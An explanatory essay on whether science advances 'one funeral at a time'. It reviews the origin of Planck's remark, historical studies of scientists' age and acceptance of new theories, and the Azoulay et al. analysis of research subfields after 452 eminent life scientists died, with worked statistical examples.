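# Evidence that fields change when a dominant scientist dies

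## What Planck claimed and how it can be tested

Planck's principle is the claim that new scientific ideas prevail because their opponents die and newcomers replace them, not because anyone persuades the opponents. It is named after Max Planck (1858–1947), the German physicist whose work on heat radiation started quantum theory. Historians, sociologists and economists have tested the claim against records of who accepted which theory and when, and of what happened to research fields after a leading figure died. Planck's own sentence can be read in several ways, and the results depend a good deal on which version of the claim is tested.

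Planck made the claim late in life, in *A Scientific Autobiography* (English translation 1949): "A new scientific truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents". Instead, he wrote, the opponents eventually die and the next generation knows the idea from the start. The German original, which appears in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Max Planck*, is a little milder. The verb *pflegt* limits the claim to what usually happens, and the opponents die out "gradually" (*allmählich*). In another essay in the same English volume, Planck called conversions rare, so a handful of converts would not refute him.

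### The quarrel behind the sentence

Planck drew the lesson from an obscure dispute about heat that came before quantum theory, though many readers take his remark to be about quantum theory itself. The psychiatrist Barondes (2014), in *Science Advances By Funerals*, tests the remark against quantum theory and objects that the theory won through experimental results. The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, introduce Planck as the pioneer of quantum mechanics and guess that he had scientific revolutions in mind.

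Planck held that heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one differs in kind from a weight sinking to the ground. A falling weight can, in principle, lift another weight and leave everything as it was. Nobody can undo a flow of heat without leaving a lasting change elsewhere. A school of physicists and chemists called the energeticists denied this difference and treated temperature like height. Planck recalled that he could not get a hearing against the authority of Wilhelm Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach. His side won through the work of Ludwig Boltzmann, who derived the one-way character of heat flow from the statistics of atoms, and Planck called his own contribution superfluous.

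Planck's story poorly supports the moral he drew from it. By his own account, someone else's better argument changed opinion. Planck also changed his own mind. During the dispute he was half hostile to atomic theory, because Boltzmann's version made the second law of thermodynamics a matter of probability and so allowed exceptions. In 1900 he used Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability to explain his own radiation formula. Two experimenters, Lummer and Pringsheim, had objected to that formula but soon withdrew their objections after finding an error in their calculations. Ostwald also accepted atoms by 1909, and he lived until 1932.

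Planck's arguments may not have fallen on deaf ears. Albert Einstein wrote in *Max Planck as Scientist* (1913) that Planck's 1896 paper against energetics had undoubtedly influenced people working in the area. The two sides also didn't divide by age. Boltzmann, whose theory won, was born in 1844, before both Ostwald (1853), who led the losing side, and Planck (1858). Planck's story is one anecdote, told by an injured party some fifty years after the event, so it is weak support for the general law that people often cite on his authority.

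### How the remark travelled

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn did much to make Planck's remark well known by quoting it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He paired it with a passage in which Darwin says he does not expect to convince experienced naturalists and puts his hope in young ones. Kuhn argued that no proof can force a scientist to leave one paradigm (a field's shared framework of theory, methods and standards) for another, so a scientist who resists a new paradigm for life does not necessarily break any rule of science.

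Kuhn nevertheless thought that opponents could be persuaded. Most scientists, he wrote, come over for one reason or another, a few at a time, until only some elderly hold-outs remain. One of his examples is the French resistance to the wave theory of light. It collapsed when Augustin Fresnel showed that there is a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a disc, which Siméon Poisson, then an opponent, had derived from the theory as an absurd consequence. Another of his examples counts against Planck for a different reason, because the opposition outlasted the original opponents. Copernicus's system made few converts for almost a century after his death, and by then its first opponents were all dead and their successors had taken up the opposition.

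The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), turned the remark against Kuhn. Kuhn had defended the single-minded pursuit of one paradigm partly by arguing that it eventually leads to that paradigm's overthrow. Feyerabend answered that it matters how the overthrow comes about. Scientists might drop a paradigm out of mere frustration, and killing its defenders would also end it. A footnote there refers the reader to Planck. So for Feyerabend the remark is a warning that a theory's disappearance is no evidence that anyone had a good argument against it.

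The wording about funerals came from the economist Paul Samuelson. He used the adage in 1975 and credited Planck, according to the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2017) in *Adage*. In a passage on the Keynesian revolution in the 1976 edition of his textbook *Economics*, Samuelson wrote that science progresses "funeral by funeral". The familiar "one funeral at a time", which people often credit to him, is a variant of that phrase. The short form mentions only the deaths and omits the new generation, which was half of Planck's sentence.

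### Age, position and exit

The saying combines three claims. The first is that older scientists accept new theories later than younger ones do. The second is that powerful scientists hold back rival work for as long as they are active. The third is that a field changes direction once such a person has gone. Planck's complaint about the authority of Ostwald and Mach concerned the second claim, and the moral he drew concerned the third. People who quote him to tease an elderly colleague are usually thinking of the first.

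Historians can test the claim about age by listing scientists who faced a new theory at the same time, finding out when each accepted it, and checking whether the older ones did so clearly later. They have done this for evolution, plate tectonics and other theories, and Azoulay and colleagues judge that such tests have given the claim little support.

Comparing how readily old and young scientists accept a theory can mislead in two ways. First, old scientists have less time left in which to convert, so counting a man who died three years after the theory appeared as a lifelong refuser biases the result toward Planck's conclusion. Second, a scientist of sixty has usually published more within the old theory than one of thirty, and holds a better post. If those commitments cause the delay, a forty-year-old with the same stake will be just as slow to convert, and age itself is not the cause.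 Kuhn came close to this distinction when he described the people who invent new paradigms as usually either young or new to the field, as a chemist of fifty-five would be after moving into biology.

The claim about position is that a dominant scientist's standing keeps rivals out, whether or not anyone is old or stubborn. This may happen through gatekeeping, meaning control over who enters a field through grants, journals, hiring or review. It may also happen through discouragement, where newcomers expect to lose an argument with a famous name and work on something else. The claim would be supported if rival work were scarcer in fields with a dominant figure than in otherwise similar fields, or if rivals did worse in grant and referee records than the quality of their work can explain. It fails if rivals enter and find funding at the usual rate under a dominant scientist. But rivals may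 also be scarce for a good reason, since some scientists dominate because their approach is the best available.

Testing whether a leader's exit changes a field requires evidence from after the departure. The claim gains support if new people publish in the field, cite different literature and take up different problems, and do so more than people in comparable fields over the same years. It loses support if the field carries on under the leader's students or changes no faster than comparable fields.

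Any of these claims can hold while the others fail:

- Old scientists may be slow to accept a theory and have no power at all. Their colleagues ignore them, the field moves on, and their deaths change nothing.
- An institute director of forty may keep rivals out of a field while being as quick as anyone to accept new theories. This is position without age.
- The director may then leave, while former collaborators keep their seats on the grant panels. Position mattered, but exit brings no change. Azoulay and colleagues report suggestive evidence that collaborators left behind can restrict entry in this way.
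- A leader who never blocked anybody may have written a third of a field's papers. After the leader's death other people fill the gap, and they bring their own interests. The field changes direction although nobody had been holding it back.

This last case matters most for interpreting the later evidence. A change after a death is evidence for exit, but it is evidence for position only if other evidence shows that the dead scientist's standing had kept the newcomers away.

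### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Exit is the easiest of the three to study because a departure has a date. But comparing the number of papers in a field before and after that date doesn't isolate the effect of the departure, since fields also grow and shrink for other reasons. Funding may rise, a new instrument may make an old question easy to answer, or researchers may run out of open questions on a topic.

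The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group. In an invented example, the leader of Field A dies while the leader of Field B, a similar field, is still alive.

| | Papers a year before the death | Papers a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field A (leader dies) | 100 | 90 | −10 |
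| Field B (leader lives) | 80 | 60 | −20 |

Looked at alone, Field A lost ten papers a year, and the death seems to have hurt it. But Field B lost twenty with its leader still at work, so something was shrinking both fields. If Field A had followed the same course it would have fallen to 80. It stands at 90. The estimated effect of the death is the difference between the two changes:

(90 − 100) − (60 − 80) = −10 + 20 = +10 papers a year.

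The sign has flipped. The fields did not have to start at the same size, since the subtraction removes any fixed gap between them.

The comparison depends on the assumption that, without the death, Field A would have changed as Field B did. Economists call this parallel trends. Nobody can observe it directly, but researchers can check whether the two fields were changing in step in the years before the death. If they were, the assumption is reasonable. If Field A was already diverging, researchers using this method will attribute to the death a trend that began earlier.

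The estimate also depends on whether the change is measured in papers or percentages. Field B lost 20 papers, a quarter of its output. If Field A would have shrunk by the same proportion without the death, from 100 papers to 75, the estimated effect is 15 papers instead of 10. The comparison field must also be unaffected by the death. Suppose that five of Field A's papers after the death came from people who would otherwise have published in Field B. Without the death, Field B would have produced 65 papers and Field A 85. The true gain to Field A would be five papers a year, but the method would give 10, because it counts the five papers both as a gain to Field A and as a loss to Field B. This is a concern here because the newcomers whom Azoulay and colleagues describe came from other fields.

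If a study compares only two fields, anything unusual that happens in either one can distort the result. A persuasive study needs many pairs so that these accidents average out. Azoulay and colleagues compared the subfields of 452 scientists who had died with matched subfields of eminent scientists who had not. They used a computer algorithm to decide which papers belonged to each subfield, and any quirks in the algorithm should affect both groups alike and largely cancel out when the two are compared.

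### Why researchers study deaths and not retirements

Even a good comparison field does not help if the state of the field caused the scientist to leave, as can happen with retirement. A scientist may retire because the grants have stopped, because the interesting problems are now in other fields, or because able successors are ready to take over. A study that attributed later changes in the field to the retirement would then have the causation backwards. Retirement is also gradual. People announce it years ahead, which gives newcomers time to move in early, and afterwards many keep an office, referee papers and advise former students. A compulsory retirement age removes the choice, but everyone still knows the date in advance.

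An unexpected death resembles an experiment that removes leading scientists from randomly chosen fields, because the timing of a heart attack or a car crash has nothing to do with whether the field was rising or falling that year. Economists call this a natural experiment, meaning that circumstances outside anyone's control determine who is affected. Death also immediately ends all influence that requires the scientist's presence, while retirement ends only some of it, and slowly.

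A death can test Planck's claim only if the scientist was still active, because otherwise it removes little from the field. Azoulay and colleagues therefore required recent papers or grants from everyone in their sample. They call these deaths "premature" only in that sense, and the average age was 61. They classed 185 of the deaths as sudden and 229 as following a long illness. During a long illness, a scientist can wind down a laboratory and colleagues can prepare, so these deaths share some of the problems of using retirements as a test. If anticipation distorts the results, fields should respond differently to the two kinds of death, which can be checked by comparing them.

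## Did older scientists accept new theories later?

Darwin expected young naturalists to take up his theory and experienced ones to resist it. The philosopher of science David Hull, with Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, checked that prediction in *Planck's Principle* (1978), the best-known test of the claim about age. They followed British scientists through the ten years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859, and used each scientist's writings to judge whether and when he accepted that species evolve.

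By 1869, 50 of the 67 scientists had accepted the theory, according to the science blog Nintil, which reviewed the research on age and scientific work. Those who accepted it averaged 39.6 years of age, and the hold-outs averaged 48.1. Age explained less than 10 percent of the variation in acceptance, and older scientists who accepted the theory took no longer to do so than younger ones. Fischer's *Max Planck on innovation and age* instead gives the sample as 78 and reports that age had no influence, citing a later note by Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Walker, *Planck's Principle Revisited* (1995). "No influence" is too strong if the hold-outs were eight and a half years older on average.

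A gap of that size can explain so little because ages varied widely within each group. If the ages in the whole sample had a standard deviation of 12 years (an assumed figure), a gap of 8.5 years between groups of 50 and 17 would account for about 9.5 percent of the variance. In such a sample, a randomly chosen hold-out would be older than a randomly chosen convert about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if age were unrelated to acceptance.

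The result about speed is weaker evidence against Planck than it looks, because it leaves out the people who had not converted by 1869. Suppose that half the scientists are young and half are old, and that each month an unconverted old scientist is half as likely to convert as an unconverted young one.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait, if everyone lived long enough to convert | 5 years | 10 years |
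| Share converted within ten years | 86% | 63% |
| Average wait among those converts | 3.4 years | 4.2 years |

Overall, about three quarters convert within the decade, as in Hull's sample. Older scientists convert half as fast, but among those who do convert, the difference between old and young is nine months. That is too small to detect reliably among fifty people whose conversions have to be dated from remarks in print. So the Darwin data are compatible with a real effect of age. They are stronger evidence against Planck's claim that opponents have to die, since about three quarters of these scientists accepted evolution within ten years.

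These scientists had accepted evolution, but not necessarily natural selection, Darwin's explanation for it. Virtually every working biologist believed in evolution by 1880, but in the last decades of the century biologists increasingly favored other explanations over natural selection. A count of scientists who accepted natural selection would have been lower and might have fallen over time.

### A method instead of a theory

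Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, asked the same question about economic history. Cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study the past, still divided the profession at the time. Diamond recorded the birth year and doctorate year of 117 people and classed each as a cliometrician or not. He wrote that there was "no special reason" for stopping at 117. Younger people were more likely to be cliometricians, and the relation was statistically significant, but year of birth again explained less than 10 percent of the variance.

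Even that may overstate how much age slows conversion. Historians who learned cliometrics as students count as accepters although they never had to change their minds. Older historians had to learn a good deal of economics and statistics to use it, and might have thought the method sound but not worth the retraining. Classifying historians by the methods they use does not distinguish these explanations from stubbornness.

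Diamond had earlier tried a test on marginal utility theory, which holds that a good's value depends on the usefulness of one more unit of it, but he judged the result to be of questionable value. He had drawn his sample from a list of economists who accepted the theory, so it included no one who rejected it. The sample was also small, and the year of acceptance was hard to determine. The economists were between 4 and 34 years old when the theory appeared in 1871, so the sample had no older economists who might have been slow to accept it.

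### Plate tectonics and the cost of being early

People usually cite Peter Messeri's study of geologists for the opposite of Planck's claim. In *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), Messeri examined the publications of 96 North American earth scientists who did relevant research in the 1960s and early 1970s. He looked for the year each scientist began working from the assumption that continents and sea floors move sideways over the Earth, instead of the older assumption that they stay put. He also collected information on their training, research interests and careers to check whether speciality or eminence accounted for any difference by age.

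Before 1966 most geologists thought the idea that continents move had been discredited. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift had met fierce hostility in the 1920s, and only a few scientists in Messeri's sample had accepted anything like it. These early adopters were the more senior scientists. Those who adopted the new view up to 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not, and those who adopted it in 1964 were twenty-three years further on. In 1966 and 1967, evidence from the sea floor, magnetism and earthquakes combined to shift opinion in favor of the new view. The age gap narrowed and then reversed, as younger scientists became more willing than older ones to accept it.

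Messeri attributed the reversal to changes in the risk of adopting a theory. In what he called a high-risk context, most of the profession thinks the theory disreputable, and a scientist who adopts it may lose standing, grants or a job. Someone with a secure post can take that risk, but a junior researcher often cannot, so seniority makes early adoption easier. In what he called a low-risk context, the theory has a respectable following and adopting it carries little risk. Attachment to their earlier work still holds people back, and older scientists have more of it, so seniority then makes adoption harder.

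A single figure for the whole period can therefore mislead. If older scientists are more likely than younger ones to accept a theory at first and less likely later, the two differences partly cancel, and the pooled correlation with age will be weak even if age mattered a good deal at each stage. This might partly explain why the correlation is so weak for Darwin's theory, though nobody can tell from the pooled figures.

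Messeri had seen the same sequence in McCann's earlier work on the eighteenth-century chemical revolution. In that revolution, Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory replaced the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. McCann examined papers written between 1760 and 1795 and found that, overall, younger authors used the oxygen theory more. But the first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men close to Lavoisier. Younger chemists adopted the theory more readily only after 1785, when chemists were converting in large numbers. Lavoisier remarked with satisfaction that the young were coming over to him, which was true of this later period.

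Two revolutions fit Messeri's prediction. The evidence is weakest for the early group, because the averages of nineteen and twenty-three years come from a small number of people. Seniority also brings more than job security. A senior geologist may have had a wider knowledge of the field, or more freedom to publish something speculative. Isolating the effect of risk would require comparing scientists of the same age with and without secure posts.

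Before 1966, older geologists were quicker than younger ones to accept plate tectonics, but hardly anyone was adopting it then. Most geologists converted later, when younger ones were quicker to accept it. Later writers tend to report only the first part of this finding. Fischer reports that older geologists accepted the theory earlier than younger ones. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, likewise write that older scholars were more eager to adopt it, "arguably" because their jobs were safer.

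Whichever scientists accepted plate tectonics first, the change was too fast for deaths to have caused it. The physicist James Trefil says the switch from a fixed to a moving Earth took less than five years. If scientific careers last thirty-five years and people retire at a steady rate, only about one scientist in seven leaves in that time. Trefil attributes the switch to overwhelming data. But the geophysicist Xavier Le Pichon, who took part, recalls in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that earth scientists adopted the model in large numbers before anyone had demonstrated it, while a few major observations still seemed to contradict it. They set those observations aside and judged that the evidence in favour outweighed them. By his account, a geologist who held out until 1970 may have been weighing the same evidence more cautiously, so late acceptance doesn't prove a closed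 mind.

Whether geologists took five years or fifty to accept the new theory depends on whether one counts continental drift and plate tectonics as the same idea. A defender of Planck can count from Wegener's first proposals in the 1910s, which puts general acceptance more than half a century later, long enough for most of his original critics to leave the field. But the theory geologists accepted was different from Wegener's. Trefil points out that Wegener's lacked a mechanism for moving the continents and included false claims, such as that the average height of the continents would increase over time. His critics were right about much of it. I can see no neutral way to decide from dates of acceptance alone whether the two theories should count as one.

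### A young opponent of the quantum

The physicist James Jeans is an awkward case for Planck because he resisted Planck's own theory. He was born in 1877, nineteen years after Planck, and was already a professor at Princeton in 1905, according to MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics. Jeans defended equipartition, a theorem of classical physics under which energy is shared equally among all the ways a system can vibrate. Applied to the radiation inside a hot oven, the theorem predicts that energy increases without limit as wavelengths get shorter, which experiments contradicted. Jeans tried to save the theorem by arguing that the radiation never settles into the equilibrium that the theorem describes. Planck's formula fitted the measurements, but it required energy to come in separate amounts.

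In 1913 Jeans publicly gave up his position. Henri Poincaré had by then argued that no theory without such jumps could produce Planck's formula. The following year Jeans wrote a survey of quantum theory for British physicists, *Report on Radiation and the Quantum-Theory*. In the preface to the second edition, Jeans (1924) recalled that most of these physicists had been suspicious of the subject, so the first edition had to be "an apologia as well as an exposition". Geoffrey Gorham's article *Planck's principle and Jeans's conversion* (1991) is about this episode.

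Jeans was in his twenties and thirties while he resisted, he had a large personal stake in the classical theory, and an argument changed his mind. This fits the view that commitment to an old theory delays acceptance of a new one more than age does. Planck's behavior fits Planck's principle better. Around 1910, in his early fifties, he refused to follow the much younger Einstein in treating light as particles, because he would not abandon the wave theory for a few arguments he considered disputable.

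Michael Polanyi, quoted in Clerestory's *Walking the Planck* (2020), said that quantum theory was finally accepted eleven years after 1900. Jeans's recollection suggests that acceptance took somewhat longer in Britain, but on either account it took well under a generation.

Jeans is only one case. In *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science* (1993), Hull argued that people who study science seldom state their claims as universal laws, so testing them requires systematic and preferably quantitative studies. He also defended crude measures, arguing that scientists use them all the time and improve them through use.

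### What the samples leave out

The measures in these studies are crude, and the samples are small. In the Darwin study, "less than 10 percent" of the variance corresponds to a correlation of up to about 0.3. With 67 people, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.3 runs from about 0.06 to 0.50, so age could explain anywhere from almost none of the variance to a quarter of it. The result therefore doesn't prove that age hardly matters.

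Historians mostly infer acceptance from published work, which introduces another bias. A scientist may change his mind years before publishing on the subject, and many never publish on it. Junior researchers write fewer of the broad essays in which people declare a view, so their conversions may look later than they were. People who left a clear record also tend to be prominent. Hull complained about historians' attention to "great men", and noted that the history of Victorian biology looks quite different once it includes the ordinary anatomists who taught in medical schools. If obscure older scientists were more stubborn than prominent ones, a sample of well-known names would miss them.

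Scientists who died before declaring a view should not be counted as having rejected the theory, but excluding them is hardly better, because Planck had in mind the people who died unconverted. It is sounder to count each scientist for as long as he lived and compare the number of conversions per year of life in each age group. A man who died in 1863 then contributes four years without a conversion, and nobody has to guess what he would have thought in 1869.

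Most of the studies also concern theories that won. If Planck was right and old opponents sometimes block a good theory permanently, that theory will not appear in any list of successful revolutions. If young scientists simply like new ideas, they should also be more likely to accept bad ones. Diamond tested this in 1988 on polywater, a supposed new form of water that excited chemists in the late 1960s and turned out to be ordinary water with impurities in it. Nintil reports that Diamond found young scientists no more likely than old ones to believe in it.

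The best evidence in Planck's favour comes from Frank Sulloway's chapter *Openness to Scientific Innovation*, in *The Wiley Handbook of Genius* (2014), which covers a much larger collection of 28 controversies between 1543 and the 1960s and almost four thousand scientists. According to Nintil's summary, scientists younger than average were 1.6 times as likely to support an innovation as those older than average, and supporters were on average 14.6 years younger than opponents. The age gap was nearly twice as large between the most committed supporters and opponents. Eminence predicted support in only some of the controversies.

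Those differences are large, and they are hard to reconcile with the philosopher Brad Wray's view, as Fischer quotes it, that Planck's principle is a myth. But the average covers very different episodes. The correlation between age and support was −0.50 for Freud's psychoanalysis, so the young were much more favourable. It was +0.09, too small to distinguish from zero, for the vitalists' nineteenth-century attempt to refute the spontaneous generation of living things. Vitalists held that life depends on something beyond chemistry, and Sulloway counted their attempt as a conservative position. The link between age and support may therefore depend on what a new theory threatens, as well as on its being new.

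### Conversion is only one way for a field to change

Studies of this kind follow people who were already at work when a theory appeared, but a field also changes as people join and leave. Sobchuk and Beheim think research on Planck's principle has given conflicting results partly because some researchers looked only at arrivals and others only at departures. They use an equation from evolutionary biology that splits any change in a group's average into the parts due to arrivals, departures and changes of mind.

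Suppose that 20 of a field's 100 scientists accept a theory. Over the next decade 30 people leave, 3 of them accepters, and 30 join, 27 of them accepters. Of the 70 who stay throughout, 28 convert. Acceptance rises from 20 percent to 72 percent, and the rise breaks down as follows:

- arrivals: 0.30 × (0.90 − 0.20) = 21 points
- departures: −0.30 × (0.10 − 0.20) = 3 points
- conversions: 28 ÷ 100 = 28 points

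Nine in ten of the scientists who left the field were opponents of the new theory, but their leaving raises support for it by only three percentage points, because eight in ten of the whole field were opponents to begin with. Newcomers add 21 points. A historian who followed only the original hundred scientists would see the conversions but miss the newcomers' contribution.

Sobchuk and Beheim applied the method to the topics of some 23,000 works of English-language fiction published between 1850 and 1940. Turnover among writers mattered more than writers changing their habits, and arrivals mattered almost twice as much as departures. Novelists face no experiments that might force them to change, so this result is a poor guide to how often scientists convert. Nobody seems to have made the same calculation for Darwin's theory or plate tectonics.

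### Resistance outside revolutions

Most of the acceptance studies concern famous revolutions, which are rare. A scientist who ignores one may face serious consequences. A geologist who still assumed fixed continents in 1975, for example, would have had trouble publishing. In ordinary research, an established scientist can ignore a new technique or a neighbouring field's results for years without embarrassment. Resistance might therefore be common in ordinary research even if it is nearly absent from the famous cases.

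Some evidence from biomedicine suggests that older scientists are slower to take up new ideas. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2015), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, searched the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 for recently introduced terms and checked who was using them. Nintil puts the rate at about 22 percent for researchers starting out and 15 percent for those forty years into their careers. Papers with a young first author and an experienced last author, normally the head of the laboratory, were the most likely to use new ideas. Scientists can use a new idea without believing it, however, and an older scientist may have good reasons to continue a productive line of work. Citation studies also show senior scientists overturning less earlier work, but Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging*, find that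 the work they do overturn is more likely to stay overturned.

The evidence gives little support to a general rule that older scientists resist new theories. Most of the scientists in the Darwin sample accepted evolution within ten years, geologists changed their minds faster than they could have been replaced, and the earliest scientists to accept that continents move were unusually senior. Older scientists do seem to have a moderate tendency to accept theories later, at least once these have become respectable, and Sulloway's figures suggest that this tendency was strong in some controversies. But age is a poor predictor of how any particular scientist will respond. Stronger evidence that senior scientists hold fields back would have to come from what they control or from what happens after they are gone.

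## What happened to research fields after 452 eminent scientists died

Azoulay and colleagues tested the claim about exit by comparing subfields that had lost a leading scientist with similar ones that had not. They measured whether a leader's exit changed who else published in the field, how much they published, and what they wrote about. Because the study covers ordinary research inside an accepted framework, it doesn't measure whether anyone converted to a new theory.

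### From 12,935 stars to 452 deaths

Azoulay and colleagues first listed 12,935 star scientists, about 5 percent of US academic life scientists. Each met at least one of eight criteria, which are described in an appendix. Five criteria covered a scientist's whole career: research grants in the top 5 percent from the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the main US funder of medical research), a place among the 250 most cited people in a broad field, 17 or more patents, and election to either of two national academies. The other three covered earlier achievements: prizes for young researchers, appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, and a special NIH award for highly rated projects. Sixty percent of the stars met the grant criterion, so a typical star in this study is the head of a well-funded laboratory and not necessarily famous outside the speciality.

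They selected everyone on this list who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. That left 452 people, or 3.5 percent of the stars. The publication records ran to 2006, so even the last deaths had three years of follow-up. On average, these scientists had published 138 papers and received $16.6 million from the NIH. Nine in ten were men. The youngest died at 34 and the oldest at 91, but 85 percent died before 70.

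### What counts as a subfield

Azoulay and colleagues defined fields using the algorithm behind the "related articles" feature of PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's free index of biomedical papers. The algorithm scores how similar two papers are from the words in their titles and abstracts and from their subject headings, which professional indexers choose from a fixed vocabulary. Defining fields by who cites whom or who works with whom would spoil this test, because a scientist's death may change both.

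Azoulay and colleagues illustrate their method with a paper from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, a yeast geneticist in San Francisco who died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. The paper, published in *Science* in 1998, described which genes budding yeast switches on as it forms spores. PubMed lists 152 papers related to it. Azoulay and colleagues removed reviews, papers published after 2006 and papers in minor journals. The remaining 72 make up one subfield. The second-closest paper, about a protein that controls the same process, has a similarity score of 94 percent, and the most distant scores 62 percent. Eight of the 72 have a past or present collaborator of Herskowitz among their authors.

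They repeated this for every paper on which a star was the last author in the five years before death, since the head of a laboratory is normally listed last in the life sciences. Herskowitz had 12 such papers and so 12 subfields. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total, with a median of four each. A subfield here is a topic like spore formation in yeast, which is much narrower than what people usually mean by a field, such as genetics. The average subfield contained 76 papers at the time of the death, and half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star had no paper in common.

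The algorithm finds the most neighbours around the date of the original paper, so the yearly number of papers in any subfield rises to a peak and then falls, whether or not anybody dies. On average the peak came about two years before the death. In the raw data, both the subfields that lost a star and the comparison subfields shrank after the death, but the ones that had lost a star shrank more slowly. A reported "increase" therefore means more papers than the comparison would predict, not more papers each year than when the star was alive.

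### Finding comparison subfields

For each of the deceased stars' papers, Azoulay and colleagues looked for papers by living stars that could serve as a comparison. A match had to meet these conditions:

- It appeared in the same journal in the same year.
- A living star was the last author, at a similar stage of career.
- It had a similar number of authors.
- It had received a similar number of citations, within broad bands such as 10 to 50.

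The study excludes any match that shared an author with the original paper or that PubMed listed as related to it. About three quarters of the deceased stars' papers had a match, and the study leaves out the rest.

Herskowitz's yeast paper had ten matches. One was a study of how the hepatitis C virus multiplies in patients, by the biophysicist Alan Perelson's group at Los Alamos. Perelson and Herskowitz received their doctorates a year apart, and both papers were well within the top 1 percent by citations. The papers are scientifically largely unrelated by design, because Herskowitz's death should not affect the comparison subfield.

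PubMed's algorithm then built a subfield around each matched paper, producing 31,142 comparison subfields belonging to 5,809 living stars, about ten for every subfield that had lost its star. By the year of death, the average subfield contained 76.3 papers if its star had died and 77.0 if not. Collaborators had written 8.5 of these in the first group and 8.6 in the second. The matching rules did not force these totals to agree, so their similarity suggests the two groups were comparable. The yearly numbers had also followed similar trends before the deaths.

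### The equation

The estimates come from one equation, which gives the expected number of papers in subfield *i* in year *t*:

expected papers = exp[ β₀ + β₁ After + β₂ (After × Treated) + f(Age) + δₜ + γᵢ ]

The terms have the following jobs:

- **γᵢ** is a constant for each subfield. It absorbs lasting differences in size, so the equation compares every subfield with its own past. (β₀, the general starting level, then has no separate work to do.)
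- **δₜ** is a constant for each calendar year. It removes the general growth in scientific publishing.
- **f(Age)** depends on the number of years since the original paper appeared, and removes the usual rise and fall.
- **After** switches from 0 to 1 in the year after the death. A comparison subfield borrows its date from the death it was matched to. β₁ captures anything that happened to both groups around that time.
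- **After × Treated** equals 1 only after a death, and only in subfields that really lost their star. β₂ is therefore the estimated effect of the death.

Because the whole expression is an exponent, the effects multiply, and exp(β₂) is a ratio of two ratios. In the invented example of Fields A and B, Field A fell to 0.90 of its earlier size after its leader died, and Field B fell to 0.75 with its leader alive. Dividing 0.90 by 0.75 gives 1.2, or 20 percent more papers than expected, so β₂ would be ln(1.2), or about 0.18.

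Azoulay and colleagues used a Poisson model for the yearly counts of papers, which can handle zeros. This matters because 31 percent of the subfield-years in the data have no papers, and the simpler approach of taking the logarithm of each count fails when the count is zero. The evidence on the effect of deaths comes from 452 deaths, however many subfields there are, and a star's subfields may rise and fall together. The researchers therefore treated each star, not each subfield, as the independent unit when they calculated the margins of error.

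### Collaborators published less and everyone else published more

The counts leave out the star's own papers, so a decline cannot be due to the star no longer publishing. Collaborators are people who had coauthored at least one paper with the star before the star died.

| Papers by | Coefficient (standard error) | Change | 95 percent interval | Papers per subfield at death | Implied change in papers |
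|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators | −0.232 (0.057) | −20.7% | −29% to −11% | 8.5 | −1.8 |
| Non-collaborators | 0.082 (0.029) | +8.5% | +2.5% to +14.9% | 67.8 | +5.8 |
| Everyone | 0.051 (0.029) | +5.2% | −0.6% to +11.4% | 76.3 | +4.0 |

The coefficient for non-collaborators is 0.082, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.025 to 0.139 (1.96 standard errors on each side). Converted to percentages with exp(x) − 1, the interval runs from 2.5 to 14.9 percent, so the data support an increase but leave its size very uncertain. For all authors together, the interval just includes zero, so the study can't establish that the subfields grew overall.

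As the last two columns show, total output rose even though collaborators' output fell 21 percent and non-collaborators' rose only 8.5 percent, because non-collaborators had written eight times as many papers. For a subfield with the average number of papers at the time of the death, these percentages amount to 5.8 papers gained and 1.8 lost. The net gain of 4.0 papers is 5.3 percent of the subfield's 76.3, close to the 5.2 percent estimated for everyone together. On these figures, the collaborators' decline offsets less than a third of the non-collaborators' gain, although Azoulay and colleagues write that it offsets most of it.

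In absolute terms the effect is small. Non-collaborators published an average of 3.3 papers a year in a subfield, so an 8.5 percent increase is about 0.28 papers a year, or one extra paper every three and a half years. Across the seven subfields that an average star had, the increase is about two papers a year.

For both changes, the gap between the two groups of subfields was slight in the first years after a death and widened steadily for as long as the data allowed. This is consistent with new people moving in, since it takes years to start a project and publish it, and is harder to explain as a burst of memorial issues and tributes. Grants moved in the same direction as papers. The number of NIH awards behind collaborators' papers fell by 23 percent, while the number behind other people's papers rose by 12 percent.

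### Most of the extra papers were well cited

Many extra papers of mediocre quality would be weak evidence that researchers had been waiting for a field's leader to go. Azoulay and colleagues therefore ranked every non-collaborator's paper by its long-run citations against all biomedical papers from the same year, about 17 million in total, and estimated the effect separately for each rank. Multiplying each percentage effect by the number of papers already in the subfield gives a rough idea of how the extra papers were distributed across ranks.

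| Citation rank | Papers per subfield at death | Change | Implied extra papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 6.7 | −3% | −0.2 |
| Second quarter | 13.4 | +1% | +0.1 |
| Third quarter | 20.0 | +3% | +0.6 |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 21.3 | +13% | +2.8 |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 5.1 | +26% | +1.3 |
| Top 1 percent | 1.3 | +38% | +0.5 |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Above that, the effect grows with each step up in citations. The largest increase is 38 percent, for papers in the top 1 percent, with an interval of 17 to 61 percent. Such papers are rare, so this amounts to only about half a paper per subfield. More than half of the extra papers were good but not exceptional, between the 75th and 95th percentiles.

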